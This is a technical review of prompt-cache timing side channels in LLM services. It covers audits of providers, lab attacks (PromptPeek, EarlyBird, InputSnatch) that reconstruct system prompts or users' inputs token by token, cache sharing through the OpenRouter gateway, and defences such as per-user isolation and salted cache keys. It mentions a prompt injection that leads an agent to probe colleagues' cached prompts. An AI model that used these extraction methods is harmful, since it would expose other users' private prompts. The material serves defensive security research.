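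Percy Liang, one of the paper's authors, co-founded Together AI, one of the 17 providers tested. The audit detected no caching at Together. According to the paper's conflict-of-interest statement, the team tested Together in the same way as the others and did not share methods or results with it before publication. The procedure is public and cheap enough that anyone with doubts could have repeated the test.

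Fireworks, one of the seven, now keeps a separate cache for each account on its shared service, "to prevent data leakage and timing attacks". A dedicated deployment uses one cache for all of the customer's requests by default. If the customer runs an application for many people, those users can share a cache, and Fireworks acknowledges a minor risk of timing attacks in this case.

Some of the negative results are also out of date. The researchers detected no prompt caching for GPT-4o mini on Azure in 2024, but Microsoft now caches prompts by default on all supported Azure OpenAI models, with no way to opt out.

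Anyone repeating the audit today would have to adapt it, because the rules for cache hits have changed. On GPT-5.6 and later models, OpenAI by default saves a prefix that ends with the latest message. If the victim and the attacker each send a single message that starts with the same 4,750 tokens but ends differently, the attacker gets no hit, even inside one account. An auditor following the original procedure would then detect caching with identical prompts but wrongly conclude that the API does not reuse prefixes. The auditor can avoid this by marking a breakpoint after the shared part in both prompts, which OpenAI lets developers do.

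In one example in DeepSeek's current documentation, the provider caches the text that two requests share only after both have finished, so the third request is the first to hit the cache. A test with a single victim request would detect no caching in that case. The auditor also has to consider which customer the provider associates with a request. The Stanford tests used accounts held directly with each provider, and *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) later extended the method to requests that reach providers through a gateway.

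## Laboratory attacks that reconstruct prompts

A cache hit only confirms a guess the attacker has already made, so to reconstruct an unknown prompt, the attacker has to combine many confirmed guesses. Three research groups have done this on their own servers. *I Know What You Asked* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents an attack called PromptPeek, *The Early Bird Catches the Leak* (Song, Pang and colleagues, 2024) describes one now usually called EarlyBird, and *InputSnatch* (Zheng, Han and colleagues, 2024) describes a third. The attacks differ in what the attacker observes and how much the attacker must know beforehand.

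| Attack | Signal | What the attacker knows beforehand | Test server |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PromptPeek | Order in which answers come back | The tokenizer and the server's scheduling rule; in some tests also part of the prompt | SGLang, Llama 2 13B, one A100 GPU |
| EarlyBird | Time to first token | The tokenizer and a large collection of similar prompts | SGLang, Llama 3.1 70B, machine with two A100 GPUs |
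| InputSnatch | Time to first token | The complete template and typical values for each field | vLLM, Llama 2 70B, eight A40 GPUs |

### Guessing one token at a time

Suppose a prompt is ten tokens long and the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens. There are 10<sup>50</sup> possible prompts, too many to try one by one. But if the server matches prefixes token by token, an attacker can guess the prompt one token at a time. An attacker who knows the first three tokens can try candidates for the fourth, keep the one that produces a longer match, and go on to the fifth. This takes at most 100,000 attempts per token, or a million for all ten. PromptPeek and EarlyBird need far fewer because the attacker uses their own language model to suggest likely continuations. After "Imagine you are", for example, "an" is a much better guess than most of the vocabulary.

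A match that is one token longer is hard to detect because it saves so little time. Song and colleagues estimate that their 70-billion-parameter model takes about 0.45 milliseconds to process one token, and almost no time to load it from the cache. Wu and colleagues avoided measuring such small differences by watching the order of the answers instead. When SGLang had more requests waiting than it could run, its default rule was to start with those that shared the longest prefix with the cache, so a correct guess overtook the wrong ones in the queue. The attacker sent padding requests along with the guesses to keep the queue full.

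Wu and colleagues report an average success rate of 95 percent when the attacker knows nothing about the prompt. The rate rises to 99 percent when the attacker knows the template and wants the user's input, and to 98 percent when they know the input and want the template. These rates count partial recoveries as successes. With no prior knowledge, the attack recovered 899 of 1,000 simple instructions in full. Of 180 prompts from PromptBase, a marketplace for prompts, it recovered only 56 in full and 102 in part. Emojis, typos and odd layouts made the wording of these prompts harder to predict.

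The instructions took an average of 2,183 guesses each, and the PromptBase prompts took 4,843. A few hard tokens account for much of the guessing. When the attacker knew the template or the input, over 90 percent of the remaining tokens took fewer than ten guesses. When the attacker knew neither, the token "Frank", in a question about the Frankish Kingdom, took 4,093 guesses.

These counts leave out the padding requests. The server ran up to 16 requests at once, and the method needs more than 32 padding requests in every round. Each round in this experiment tested a single guess, so the total traffic must have been over 30 times the published count. The attacker also shared the server with only one simulated user.

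### What EarlyBird recovered

Song and colleagues used EarlyBird to steal system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer places before every user's question. An attacker can make the application resend its system prompt at any time, which makes it easier to attack in that respect than another person's message. The researchers took 200 targets from a public collection of over 350,000 synthetic system prompts and trained the attacker's model on the rest, which were prompts of the same kind.

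With one timing per token, the attack correctly identified 88 percent of cached tokens and misclassified 10 percent of uncached ones as cached. With ten timings per token, it identified 99 percent and misclassified only 0.3 percent. The lower false-alarm rate matters because the attacker usually tries several wrong tokens before the right one. EarlyBird needed 5.57 guesses per token on average, about 4.6 of them wrong. At a false-alarm rate of 10 percent, the attacker would accept a wrong guess for nearly 40 percent of the prompt's tokens, compared with between 1 and 2 percent at a rate of 0.3 percent.

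For every guess, the attacker took ten timings of the candidate and ten of a control prompt that was sure to miss the cache. This gives the published average of about 111 queries per recovered token, which evidently leaves out the requests used to clear the cache between measurements. The researchers cleared it by sending irrelevant prompts until the server discarded its older entries, which took about five seconds each time. At that rate, recovering a single token would take several minutes.

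The reported success rate of 89.0 percent is for individual tokens, not whole prompts. Among the 200 targets, the 100 most successful attempts recovered an average of 11.58 tokens, or about one short sentence. The longest recovery was 81 tokens of instructions for a travel planner, which took 10,260 queries and ended mid-sentence. If every token had the same 89 percent chance of being recovered, an attacker would get 20 in a row about 10 percent of the time and 50 in a row about 0.3 percent of the time. Song and colleagues attribute most failures to the attacker's language model. They stopped after 80 wrong guesses at any position, and say that a better model would recover more of a prompt.

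### Known forms and free text

Standard vLLM stores keys and values in blocks of 16 tokens, and only a complete block can produce a cache hit, so an attacker can't test one token at a time. Zheng and colleagues avoided this limit by attacking an application whose template they knew, a medical form with fields for age, gender, disease history, symptoms, duration and main complaint. Their attack, InputSnatch, guesses one field at a time and estimates from the response time how many blocks matched. The researchers extracted about 16,000 records from real conversations between patients and doctors, used most of them to learn which values tend to occur together, and kept 200 for testing.

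The attacker then faced realistic limits of five minutes, 5,000 requests a minute, and enough memory for 250,000 cached tokens. The best method for recovering the disease field got it exactly right in 62 percent of cases. A different method was best at recovering the whole form, succeeding in 12.5 percent of cases after about 1,100 attempts on average. Some of this success came from how predictable the answers were, since a baseline that picked values at random from what it had learned still found the disease 45.5 percent of the time. Without the limits, the best method recovered 49 percent of complete forms, but it needed about 500,000 attempts and nearly 22 hours on average. Most caches would have discarded the victim's entry long before then.

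Short fields with few possible values are the easiest to reconstruct. In one of Wu and colleagues' examples, a fitness template had fields for gender, age, weight and height, and PromptPeek recovered all four with 60 guesses, again without counting the padding.

A known template can greatly reduce the number of guesses an attacker needs. If an attacker knows everything in a form except a date of birth, and the date falls within an 80-year range, there are about 29,000 possibilities. At 5,000 requests a minute, the attacker could try them all in just under six minutes and would find the right one in about three on average. If the private part is instead 16 tokens of free text that fill one block, guessing is much harder. Even if a language model narrowed each position to 50 plausible tokens, there would be 50<sup>16</sup> combinations, or about 1.5 × 10<sup>27</sup>, and the attacker would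 learn nothing until all 16 tokens were right. On a server that matches single tokens, the same text would take at most 16 × 50 = 800 guesses.

The calculation assumes that the attacker never mistakes a miss for a hit. At EarlyBird's false-alarm rate of 0.3 percent, 29,000 wrong dates would produce nearly 90 false hits, which the attacker would have to tell apart from the real one.

Addagada (2026) makes a similar comparison in *Governing the KV Cache*. A block of 16 unknown tokens from a vocabulary of 152,000 has about 10<sup>83</sup> possible contents, while an eight-digit account number has 10<sup>8</sup>. Trying every account number would still take two weeks at 5,000 requests a minute. But an attacker who has a number needs only one request to check whether it is in the cache. Without reconstructing any text, an attacker with a list of customers could find out who had recently used a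 service. Larger blocks don't prevent this, because the attacker can fill in the rest of the block from the template.

Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that InputSnatch can't identify the person whose medical form it has recovered, which limits what an attacker can do with the form. But Wu and colleagues point out that some prompt templates include identifying details, such as the customer's name and account number in a banking assistant's prompt.

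Semantic caches make guessing even easier because they accept approximate matches. Song and colleagues tested GPTCache, an open-source semantic cache, with requests that linked a named person to an illness. Five differently worded probes detected 95.4 percent of the matching requests. They also gave a false alarm for 15.2 percent of requests that named the same person with a different illness, which is probably the most harmful mistake here. The published average false alarm rate of 5.6 percent is lower because half of the non-matching requests were about unrelated subjects. Zheng and colleagues also attacked GPTCache, using questions to a legal advice service. They recovered the general meaning of 43 to 100 percent of the questions, depending on the area of law, with about 30 test questions in each area.

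### Success rates in later summaries

Later writers often quote these results without explaining what they measure. Addagada's results table gives all three attacks a 100 percent success rate against an undefended cache. These figures come from a simulation in which every probe of a shared entry is a hit by design, and Addagada calls them "analytic controls, not empirical findings". But the paper's introduction also gives 100 percent for the original EarlyBird study, whose own figure was 89.0 percent of tokens. For InputSnatch, the introduction correctly gives 62 percent for the disease field and 13.5 percent for symptoms.

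The original result closest to 100 percent comes from PromptPeek, which recovered all 153 role-playing prompts in full on Llama 3 8B, a model whose cache entries take up less memory. Most of these prompts begin with "I want you to act", which makes them unusually easy to guess. Addagada also describes PromptPeek as comparing response times across a list of plausible prompts, but Wu and colleagues reconstructed text from the order of the answers.

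The blog post *Prompt Cache as Covert Channel* (tianpan.co, 2026) reports that EarlyBird has an accuracy of 92.3 percent and uses an average of 234 queries per token. These numbers may come from an earlier version of the paper, since Gu and colleagues also mention over 200 measurements per token. The post also wrongly credits EarlyBird with the Stanford audit's finding of global cache sharing at seven commercial providers.

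Addagada points out that success rates are comparable only when the attackers have the same goal and the same prior knowledge. EarlyBird's 89 percent is for the next token of a system prompt and InputSnatch's 62 percent is for one field of a form, so neither figure is the chance of reading a stranger's prompt.

### Whether prompt extraction is practical

Gu and colleagues, whose own extraction attempts failed, object that one wrong token ends the search, because no later guess can match. They also say that a measurement is hard to repeat once the attacker's own probe is in the cache. They add that Song and colleagues ran EarlyBird without network delays, knew what kind of prompts to expect, and cleared the cache between measurements. For these reasons, they consider such attacks "currently unlikely to be real-world privacy threats".

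The objection about repeated measurements is strongest for private messages. Clearing the cache removes the victim's prompt along with the attacker's earlier guesses. EarlyBird could continue because the attacker made the chatbot load its system prompt again, but an attacker cannot reload a message that another user sent once. The attacker would then have only one timing for each guess and, with EarlyBird's 10 percent false alarm rate, would soon accept a wrong token.

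PromptPeek largely avoids this problem because the order of the answers shows a match on the first try. However, the guesses and padding must all reach the machine that holds the victim's prompt, and there must be enough of them to fill its queue. A large provider spreads requests over many machines and may limit how many each customer can send. Wu and colleagues did not test a public cloud service, and they describe reaching the right machine as difficult. An attacker would benefit, though, when providers route similar prompts to the same machine.

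Song and colleagues carried out one attack over the internet, with a more modest goal. They built an application that summarized documents through DeepSeek's public API. All the application's users shared one account, so DeepSeek's separation of customers did not protect them from one another. The attacker had copies of 200 documents and tried to tell which ones another user had uploaded. The attack was right 89 percent of the time on average, with a false-alarm rate of 5 percent.

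The documents had between 12,000 and 24,000 tokens, compared with 5,000 in the Stanford audit, which probably explains why the timing difference at DeepSeek was visible this time. The attack recovered no unknown text, but a law firm's opponents could learn a good deal from knowing that the firm had just uploaded a particular contract. Song and colleagues did not try to clear the caches of commercial services because this could have affected other customers, so whether an attacker could clear them remains untested.

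### Competing requests and the timing signal

One way other users' requests can hinder an attacker on a real server is by filling its memory. Wu and colleagues found that PromptPeek recovered shorter pieces of text when they simulated more than 200 users, because new requests pushed the victim's prompt out of the cache before the attack finished. This is a light load, since each simulated user sent 40 requests every three hours, and 200 users together sent less than one request a second to a single GPU.

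Other requests also make response times less regular. Abu Bakar (2026) measured this effect in *Characterizing Contention-Induced Reliability Collapse in KV-Cache Timing Side Channels*, using a vLLM server that ran an 8-billion-parameter model on one GPU and was in use by real users during the experiments. Abu Bakar added "workers", programs that send requests continuously, and compared the response times of cached and uncached test prompts.

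The main measure was Cohen's *d*, the difference between the average hit and miss times divided by the typical spread of the times. A value near zero means that hit and miss times overlap almost completely. The first sustained load weakened the signal most, with two added workers reducing *d* from 0.78 to 0.21. With four and eight workers, *d* was 0.14 and 0.08, but these further drops were small enough to be due to chance.

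In a longer series of 120 runs, Abu Bakar measured how much of the time the test requests overlapped with the added ones. He also calculated AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen hit is faster than a randomly chosen miss (guessing gives 0.5). AUROC was 0.650 with no added load, fell to 0.531 at about 61 percent overlap, and rose to 0.574 when the overlap was almost complete. The order was the same in a further experiment that alternated between light, medium and full load, so the time of day probably didn't cause the dip.

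Uneven load seems to interfere more than steady load. *d* had a correlation of −0.42 with variation in the number of simultaneous requests and −0.11 with the amount of overlap. This may be because a burst of traffic slows only one of two measurements, hiding the effect of the cache, while a constant load slows both. Abu Bakar could not see the server's scheduling decisions, so this remains a hypothesis.

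An attacker could try to overcome the noise by repeating the test and taking a majority vote. Abu Bakar calculates that a vote over nine attempts would be right 90 percent of the time with no added load, 56 percent at the worst point and 70 percent at full load. These figures are optimistic for an attack on a private message because the calculation treats the attempts as independent, and because Abu Bakar controlled which test prompts were in the cache, which an attacker usually can't do.

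The collapse also appeared on a different system, where vLLM split the model between two GPUs in separate machines. Four workers reduced *d* from 3.42 to 0.51. Two tests with SGLang, the engine that PromptPeek and EarlyBird attacked, were inconclusive because SGLang shared its hardware with the busy vLLM server, leaving no quiet period for comparison.

The signal varied even without added workers. On the main server, *d* averaged 1.13 in the first experiment and 0.25 in a later one, possibly because real users were sending more requests by then. Abu Bakar concludes that "contention is not a defense", since an attacker can wait until traffic is low. A provider that tests for timing leaks only when its servers are busy could miss one that attackers can exploit when traffic is low.

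## The OpenRouter gateway study

A gateway creates the same problem as the shared developer account in Song and colleagues' DeepSeek experiment, but on a larger scale. The gateway OpenRouter has more than 10 million users, according to *KeyPooling*. It normally forwards their requests under its own accounts, so a provider that keeps its promise to separate caches by organization still treats all of them as one organization. Two strangers who use OpenRouter can therefore share a cache.

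Between November 12 and December 8, 2025, Fahey, of Northeastern University, tested whether this happens in practice and presented the results in *CacheProbe* at a security workshop in May 2026.

### Three routes, one or two accounts

Fahey played both victim and attacker at three providers that document isolation by organization. The models were GPT-4o mini at OpenAI, gpt-oss-20b at Groq and Qwen3 8B at Fireworks. Requests reached each provider by three routes:

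- directly, with no gateway
- through OpenRouter's default route, under OpenRouter's credentials
- through OpenRouter with the user's own provider key, an option called "bring your own key" (BYOK)

Fahey ran two tests on every route. In one, the victim and attacker used the same account, to check that the cache works at all. In the other, they used different accounts, to check whether accounts share the cache. This makes six scenarios per provider and 18 in total.

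Comparing the routes helps identify the cause of any cache sharing. If a provider shared one cache among all its customers, two accounts would get hits on each other's prompts even with direct access. If OpenRouter's software caused hits regardless of whose credentials it used, they would also appear with users' own keys. Hits on only the default route therefore suggest that the pooled credentials are the cause.

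Each test had 250 rounds. In every round, Fahey timed a new random prompt as a cache miss, sent a different random prompt as the victim, and then timed the attacker's probe. The prompts were 4,096 tokens long, and the probe matched the first 3,891 tokens of the victim's prompt. The paper's total of about 9,000 requests evidently includes only the two timed requests in each round, and adding the victim's prompts brings it to 13,500.

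Fahey looked for cache hits in two ways. The first was the Stanford audit's timing test, with the same threshold of 10<sup>−8</sup>. The second used the count that some providers return in a metadata field called `cached_tokens`. A probe counted as a hit if this count exceeded 90 percent of the shared prefix, or about 3,500 tokens. A test was positive by metadata if more than half of its probes were hits.

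Fahey reported caching if either method detected it. This rule makes missed leaks less likely but false alarms more likely, so it is "conservative", as Fahey calls it, only about missing leaks.

### Sharing on the default route only

Fahey tested with two accounts and found cache sharing at all three providers on OpenRouter's default route, but at none of them on the other two routes.

| Provider | Direct access | OpenRouter's default route | OpenRouter with users' own keys |
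| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | None detected (*p* = 0.69) | 4.8% of probes hit, by metadata (*p* = 0.61) | None detected (*p* = 0.16) |
| Groq | None detected (*p* = 0.0083) | 100% hit, by metadata (*p* = 0.0017) | None detected (*p* = 0.69) |
| Fireworks | None detected (*p* = 0.61) | Detected by timing (*p* = 4.1 × 10<sup>−15</sup>) | None detected (*p* = 0.61) |

The p-values come from the timing test. Each of the nine same-account tests detected caching by at least one method, so the negative results in the table are not simply due to caches that never worked.

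The 100 percent figure for Groq may not cover every probe. Fahey writes that all the samples "that reported cached token counts" passed the 90 percent mark, so some probes may have returned no count. The evidence of sharing is still strong, because each prompt was a new string of thousands of random letters that only the victim's request could have put in the cache.

The same reasoning applies to OpenAI, where 12 of 250 probes (4.8 percent) were hits. This is far below the 50 percent that Fahey's rule requires, and a footnote in the results table marks the exception. Even one hit on a stranger's random prompt shows that isolation failed, so the 50 percent rule is wrong for deciding whether isolation ever fails, though it is reasonable for deciding whether a cache normally works.

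Fahey does not explain why the rate at OpenAI was so low. When both roles used the same OpenRouter account, the test passed the metadata rule, so presumably more than half the probes were hits. Something must have prevented hits between different users most of the time. OpenRouter may have spread its users over several OpenAI accounts. In a later experiment with a pool of two keys, *KeyPooling* found hits in all three trials where two customers' requests used the same key, and in none of the three where the keys differed. OpenAI may also have sent different users' requests to different machines.

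### What the timing test could not detect

A 4.8 percent hit rate is too low for the timing test to detect. Suppose the other 95.2 percent of probes took as long as ordinary misses. The gap between the cumulative curves for probes and misses at any time *t* is then

$$F_{\text{probe}}(t) - F_{\text{miss}}(t) = 0.048\,\left[F_{\text{hit}}(t) - F_{\text{miss}}(t)\right] \le 0.048.$$

The gap would reach 0.048 only if every hit were faster than every miss. With 250 samples of each kind, the threshold is about 0.28. Two sets of 250 times from the same distribution typically differ by about 0.07 by chance, so the leak's effect would be smaller than the usual noise. Fahey would have needed more than 8,000 samples of each kind to detect it by timing.

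Timing also failed to detect caching at Groq, although metadata showed cache hits throughout. The p-value of 0.0017 corresponds to a gap of about 0.17. If the gap was real and stayed that size, around 700 samples of each kind would have been enough to detect it.

Another result from Groq shows that a significant timing difference does not always mean that hits are faster. With direct access and a single account, the test gave a p-value of 3.8 × 10<sup>−11</sup>, well below the threshold, but hits averaged 0.766 seconds and misses 0.460. The published p-values fit the two-sided version of the test, which counts a gap in either direction. A few very slow responses could have raised the average for hits, or most hits could have been slower. Only the metadata confirms that Groq was caching, and an attacker who looked for fast answers could have drawn the wrong conclusion.

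Averages were misleading at OpenAI too. When two accounts used their own keys, probes averaged 1.27 seconds and misses 1.58, although there was no sign of a shared cache.

The paper also contains some inconsistencies. The text gives p-values of 0.13 to 0.69 for the direct-access tests with two accounts, but the table has 0.0083 for Groq, and the 0.13 comes from a single-account test at OpenAI. The error makes the direct results look cleaner than they were, but it doesn't overturn them. Six of the tests should have shown no sharing, and the chance of at least one p-value that low in six tests is about 5 percent. Groq also reported no cached tokens in that test. For Fireworks, the text lists no metadata, but the table records a detection by metadata in one same-account test. This doesn't affect the finding of sharing at Fireworks, which is based on timing.

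Fahey also overstates an earlier result, crediting Gu and colleagues with showing that token-by-token reconstruction is feasible across major providers. Gu and colleagues' own extraction attempts failed. *CacheProbe* shows that one OpenRouter user could confirm a guess about another user's prompt, but Fahey did not try to recover unknown text.

### Metadata compared with timing

Metadata was much more reliable than timing wherever it was available. In the six same-account tests at OpenAI and Groq, metadata detected caching every time, while timing detected it only once, in the Groq test where cache hits were slower on average. Timing detected no caching at OpenAI, although Gu and colleagues had used it to detect caching of the same model a year earlier, which shows that the timing signal can change quickly.

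*KeyPooling*, published in August 2026, reduces the metadata test to four requests. Customer A sends a new prompt, B sends the same prompt, A repeats it, and the last request is an unrelated new prompt. Cached-token counts of 0, 1,408, 1,408 and 0 mean that B read A's cache. Counts of 0, 0, 1,408 and 0 mean that the cache worked but B could not reach it. If A's repeat also misses, the prompt may never have entered the cache, so the test is inconclusive. The fourth request checks for a provider that reports cached tokens for everything. The study's OpenRouter tests used 156 requests and cost 66 cents in total.

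The same paper includes a small timing comparison of 151 cache hits and 229 misses, in which timing distinguished hits from misses barely better than guessing. The researchers had not designed that dataset for timing, so the result is weak evidence of what a careful timing attack could achieve.

An exact cached-token count also makes it easier for an attacker to recover text. *KeyPooling* tested this on a relay (another name for a gateway) that served a Grok model, using one account to recover a secret eight-word sequence from another account's prompt. Each word was one of four known candidates. The correct word raised the cached-token count by exactly one compared with a control prompt, so the attack could recover one word at a time. It used three requests per candidate plus some checks, for a total of 128 requests. EarlyBird needed twenty timings for each guess.

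This case was very favourable to the attacker, who already knew the roughly 960 preceding words and had only four candidates for each unknown word, making 65,536 possible sequences. The researchers tried twice with eight candidates per word but had to stop both times when one response missed the cache. They found no reliable way to extract arbitrary text.

Attackers can more easily learn the preceding text for coding agents, because many of these agents start every request with the same published instructions. *KeyPooling* examined 17 such openings and found that 15 contained nothing that changed between runs, such as a date or folder name. The parts an attacker could reproduce had a median length of 2,632 tokens.

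A provider could respond by hiding the `cached_tokens` field, but this would hinder auditors as well as attackers. Auditors would need many more samples without it, and Fahey would have found only the Fireworks leak of the three. That leak also shows that a cache can be exposed even when there is no count to read.

Hiding the cached-token count may not conceal cache hits, because customers pay less for cached tokens and OpenRouter reports the discount on each request in a separate field. Groq reports prompt processing time separately from queueing time, which would remove much of the noise in an outside measurement. Fahey's timing test used only the total delay the customer sees.

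OpenAI rounds the cached-token count down to a multiple of 128 on models before GPT-5.6. This hides most one-token differences, but an auditor can still tell whether a long prompt was in the cache. Auditors have to account for such rules when they set the cutoff for a hit. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.5 saves prefixes only at intervals of 2,048 tokens, so it might report around 2,000 cached tokens for Fahey's 3,891-token match. Fahey's 90 percent rule would then count a real hit as a miss.

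### Pooled credentials in other gateways

Fahey could not see what OpenRouter sent to the providers, so *CacheProbe* infers from the pattern of cache hits that OpenRouter pools credentials. *KeyPooling* objects that switching to a user's own key changes several things at once, including who owns the credentials, which machines serve the request and how the provider schedules it. The comparison therefore can't prove which change stopped the sharing.

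*KeyPooling* tested this more directly by changing one thing at a time at an unnamed provider, in 15 trials run in random order. When two customers shared a credential and a cache label, there were cache hits in all five trials. There were none in the five trials with separate credentials, and none in the five with separate labels. If the change made no difference, a five-to-zero split in either direction would have a probability of 0.008.

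They also ran five open-source gateways on their own machines and recorded what each one sent to OpenAI and Anthropic. None of the gateways chose a provider credential based on which customer sent the request. When two customers shared a credential, one could read the other's cache through every gateway and at both providers. Adding more credentials doesn't help by default, because three of the gateways pick a new one for every request, which spreads each customer's prompts across all the caches.

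Of 28 popular closed models on OpenRouter itself, the researchers found sharing in 12, got a negative result for one and inconclusive results for 11, and did not test the other four. The 12 models account for about a third of the tokens processed by the eligible models, but only 7.1 percent of all OpenRouter traffic. These figures include all of the 12 models' traffic, so the portion that other users could probe may be much smaller.

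### Who can separate a gateway's users

Fahey describes a gap in responsibility between the two companies. The provider isolates organizations as promised and has no reason to suspect that millions of unrelated users share one organization's account. OpenRouter knows who its users are but may not know how the provider's cache works. This fairly explains how the leak arose, but OpenRouter has known about the problem since Fahey reported it in November 2025. It is also the only one of the two companies that knows which user sent each request.

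OpenRouter's options for addressing the leak depend on the provider. Fireworks now accepts an isolation key with each request and does not share cached prompts between requests with different keys. A gateway could set a different key for each user, and Bifrost, another gateway, can already pass such keys on. Weights & Biases' *Prefix caching* describes a similar option for customers of its hosted models. Groq's caching documentation mentions no equivalent, and customers can't turn caching off.

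OpenRouter can't realistically open a separate provider account for every user either. According to *KeyPooling*, OpenAI creates extra organizations only on request, and Anthropic allows 100 workspaces per organization. If OpenRouter split 10 million users evenly among 100 workspaces, each workspace would have 100,000 users.

OpenAI recommends that developers give each customer a separate `prompt_cache_key`. On the models available when Fahey ran the tests, this key influenced routing but did not isolate customers' caches from one another. OpenAI uses the key to help choose a machine, so requests with different keys tend to go to different machines. But the number of machines is limited, so two users with different keys can end up on the same one.

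On GPT-5.6 and later models, the key's main purpose is to keep customers separate, but OpenAI claims only that it "helps prevent" probing, without guaranteeing isolation. The protection also depends on who chooses the key. When *KeyPooling* let customers choose their own keys on one gateway, an attacker who copied the victim's key got a cache hit in all three trials. When the gateway instead replaced the customer's key with one derived from their identity, the attacker got no hits in three trials.

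Fahey first contacted OpenRouter on November 14, 2025, and sent a draft of the paper on December 12. OpenRouter acknowledged the report and asked to see the code, which was still private. Fahey sent an invitation and heard nothing more.

*KeyPooling* reproduced the leak in August 2026, nine months after the first report. Two accounts on one default route got cache hits in all five trials, but in none of five when they used their own keys. OpenRouter's caching guide explains how to get more cache hits and read the token counts, but does not mention isolation between users. According to the guide, OpenRouter sends one provider, Z.AI, a key derived from each user's account to improve the hit rate, so OpenRouter can already pass on a separate identifier for each user. For sensitive data, Fahey recommends using one's own provider key or going to the provider directly, which gives up some of the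 convenience and pricing that attract people to OpenRouter.

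## Designs that isolate the cache

A gateway such as OpenRouter, or any company that runs a model, could stop its users from sharing a cache. Some defences prevent one customer's request from reusing what another's left in the cache. Others allow the reuse but delay the answer so that nobody notices it. In published results, the effect on waiting time ranges from almost none to more than doubling it, depending mostly on how much of their prompts customers have in common.

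### Turning caching off

A serving engine can discard the KV cache at the end of every request. vLLM does this when prefix caching is turned off, according to *Kv cache when disable Prefix Caching*, a thread on vLLM's forum. No request can then reuse another's cached entries, which removes the side channel.

This gives up everything that caching saves. Addagada sent prompts of about 2,100 tokens to a 7-billion-parameter model on one A100 GPU. The first token took 149.6 milliseconds when the server computed the prompt from scratch and 32.8 milliseconds when the prompt was in the cache. Clearing the cache at the end of each session keeps more of the savings but is less secure, because an attacker can still probe during the session. In Addagada's simulation of this design, an attack modelled on PromptPeek succeeded 19.5 percent of the time and one modelled on InputSnatch succeeded 9.8 percent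 of the time.

Few providers would turn off caching for everybody, but a customer can sometimes turn it off for a single request. On GPT-5.6 and later models, OpenAI offers an "explicit" mode that caches text only up to breakpoints the developer marks. A request with no breakpoints doesn't use the cache at all. A developer can also put one breakpoint between the standard instructions and the user's message. The message then never enters the cache, so nobody can test guesses about it. A form that a user fills in once loses little of the benefit of caching this way, but a long conversation loses most of it, because each turn resends all the earlier ones. The developer has to decide in advance what to cache, since OpenAI provides no way to clear an entry by hand.

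### A separate cache for each user

Giving each user a separate cache prevents cache hits on other users' prompts. *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (Chu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared this arrangement with a single shared cache. Isolation lengthened the time to first token (TTFT) by 2 to 9 percent on Llama 2 13B and by 8 to 39 percent on Llama 2 70B. In multi-turn chats on larger models, the increase was 50 percent for Qwen3-235B and 118 percent for DeepSeek-R1.

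The penalty also depends on whether users repeat their own prompts or each other's. In one collection of chats that Chu and colleagues examined, the reuse rate was 31 percent within a user's own prompts and 9 percent between users. In a collection of task prompts, it was zero within users and 63 percent between them. Giving each user a separate cache would preserve most of the reuse in the first collection and none in the second.

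Separating organizations reduces throughput much less than separating individual users. In *Isonomy*, Sun and Xiao (2026) found that isolation by account kept 94.5 percent of the throughput of full sharing. This is probably because a developer's standing instructions appear mostly in that developer's own account, so isolating accounts blocks little reuse. However, all of an application's users still share a cache, as do all users whose requests a gateway sends under one credential.

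Sun and Xiao argue that even colleagues should not share a cache by default. An API key lets its holder send requests and run up charges, but they think it should reveal nothing about other requests made with the same key. They are mainly concerned about AI agents, which send requests that nobody reviews. A prompt injection in a web page could make an agent test guesses about what others in the company have asked. Someone who stole a key could do the same.

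### Adding a salt to the cache key

An engine can also isolate tenants inside a single cache by changing how it labels entries. vLLM divides a prompt into blocks and labels each one with a key, a hash of the block's tokens and the previous block's key. Its documentation describes an optional `cache_salt` field, which adds an extra value to the first hash so that only requests with the same salt can reuse each other's blocks. According to *CacheSolidarity*, vLLM added the field after CVE-2025-46570, a public security notice about timing leaks from shared caches.

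A toy hash shows the effect. Suppose each block holds two tokens, numbered *a* and *b*, and the engine computes the block's key as

$$h_j = (37\,h_{j-1} + 11\,a_j + b_j) \bmod 1000,$$

where "mod 1000" means keeping the last three digits. The starting value *h*<sub>0</sub> is the salt, or zero if there is none. Tenants A and B both send the tokens 12, 45, 83, 27. Without a salt, the first key is 11 × 12 + 45 = 177. The second is 37 × 177 + 11 × 83 + 27 = 7,489, which becomes 489.

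| Request | Salt | Key of first block | Key of second block |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A or B, no salt | 0 | 177 | 489 |
| A, salted | 514 | 195 | 155 |
| B, salted | 208 | 873 | 241 |

Without salts, the engine looks up keys 177 and 489 for B's request, finds the entries it stored for A's request, and gets a hit. With salts, it looks up 873 and 241 and finds neither. It adds the salt only once, but every later key changes too, because the engine uses each key to compute the next.

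Anyone could reverse this toy hash. KVGov, Addagada's design, uses standard cryptographic functions instead:

$$\sigma_p = \mathrm{HMAC}_K(\text{secret}, p), \qquad h_0 = H(\sigma_p \,\|\, \text{first block's tokens})$$

Here *p* is the user's authenticated identity, *K* is a key that only the server holds, and *h*<sub>0</sub> is now the key of the first block. HMAC is a hash that nobody can compute without *K*, so an attacker who knows the victim's user name still can't work out the salt. In Addagada's benchmark, this added 1.3 microseconds per request. The main drawback is that it loses as much reuse as separate caches do.

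KVGov differs from plain vLLM in who controls the salt. vLLM accepts whatever salt comes with the request and uses none if the field is empty. The application or gateway must therefore derive the salt from the user's login and discard any value the user supplies. Otherwise, an attacker can copy the victim's salt, as *KeyPooling* did with a cache key. Weights & Biases offers the same field for its hosted models, so its customers have the same responsibility.

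Addagada tested the defence only in simulation, where a salted probe could never match another tenant's entry. The reported attack success rate of zero therefore follows from the design and isn't evidence about a real implementation. In practice, the defence is more likely to fail through a programming error, such as a code path that omits the salt. Salting also doesn't protect a semantic cache, because similar questions remain similar whatever salt accompanies them. It doesn't erase memory either, so it can't help if a fault gives one request access to memory that still holds another's data.

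Developers who can't change the engine can get a similar effect by changing the layout of the prompt. With blocks of 16 tokens, two prompts share 124 blocks if they first differ at token 1,990, and none if they first differ at token 5. An application that puts a customer identifier at the beginning therefore separates its customers almost completely. OpenAI recommends putting user-specific content at the end instead, because that produces more cache hits.

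### The common system prompt

Global sharing saves the most computation on text that begins many people's prompts, usually the system prompt. The system prompt is often the least private part, since every user of an application sends the same one. In Addagada's example, 2,000 tokens of common instructions come before 119 private ones. Full isolation makes the server process all 2,119 tokens for each new user, although only 119 need protection.

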